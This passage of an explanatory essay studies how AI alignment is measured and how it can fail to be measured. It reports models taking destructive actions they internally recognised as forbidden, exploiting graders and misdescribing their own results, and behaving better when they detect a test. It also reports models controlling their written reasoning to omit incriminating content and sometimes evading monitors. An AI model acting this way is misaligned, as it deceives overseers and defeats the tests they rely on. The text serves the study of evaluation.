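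Internal measurements can also show that a model represents a rule and breaks it anyway. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models in 2026, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal activity indicated it recognized these actions as transgressions while taking them. Training had evidently been more reliable at teaching the model to recognize forbidden actions than at teaching it to avoid them.

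Anyone can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but that reasoning is also output, and a model may be able to control it. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, but concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

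An internal measurement remains independent of behavior training only if developers do not train on it. If breeders had selected foxes for low cortisol, they might have got animals with underactive glands that were as frightened as ever. Training could likewise suppress a warning feature inside a model while other parts of the model produced the same behavior. Developers who use an internal measurement to choose among versions of a model face a milder form of this problem.

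### Better scores from models that recognize tests

In 2026 the leading models generally behaved better in safety tests than their predecessors, but they also recognized tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 by most measures of alignment, but mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The company also found that Mythos 5 had considerable awareness of being tested, which did not always show in its text. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to nearly the American level in a few months.

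When both trends occur together, a better score could mean a better disposition, better recognition of tests, or both. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognize tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioral tests as evidence of alignment.

OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehavior as Sol. This is better evidence than results from invented blackmail stories, because tasks drawn from real work should be harder to recognize as tests. But Transformer points out that Astra is unusually aware of being evaluated, so it may behave well in order to pass. And if the monitors relied partly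 on Astra's written reasoning, some of the drop in warnings could be because that reasoning reveals less.

A more direct experiment is to tell a model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) did this with two Anthropic models, using a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. In one condition, the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of how AI agents behave.

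| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it had been told about the benchmark, as a masking model would. Fable 5.1 behaved about the same whether or not it had been told. It was the worse model by this measure, but its test score was a better guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

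The 34 percent figure may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat when it did not suspect a test. Suppose it had already recognized half of the unlabeled runs as tests and cheated in 7 percent of those. To reach 34 percent overall, it would have had to cheat in 61 percent of the others, slightly more often than Fable 5.1.

One alternative explanation is that the added line may have made it clearer that the shortcut was unwelcome, and a model that follows instructions better would respond more strongly to it. A line asking for an honest solution without mentioning a benchmark would be a useful control. The experiment took only a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative and later withdrew a title that called the model paranoid.

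On a wider set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 sometimes described its solutions falsely, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. It also exploited weaknesses in how graders checked its work about as often as Opus 5.5 did. The improvement seems to have been largest where the opportunity to cheat was easiest to recognize as a trap.

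Researchers could look for masking more directly by suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested and repeating the test. If the model then behaved worse, its earlier good behavior would have depended partly on recognizing the test. If it behaved the same, that would be some evidence of a stable disposition, provided the researchers had suppressed the whole representation and nothing else.

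Developers do not treat good test scores as sufficient. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer (Moon, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, 2026). In December, AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that the company's newer models can often detect when they are being tested. OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that actively search for misbehavior (*How we measure alignment*, 2026). Monitoring real use comes closest to observing a fox in somebody's house, because the situations are real, but it can only show what a model does with the opportunities it has had so far.
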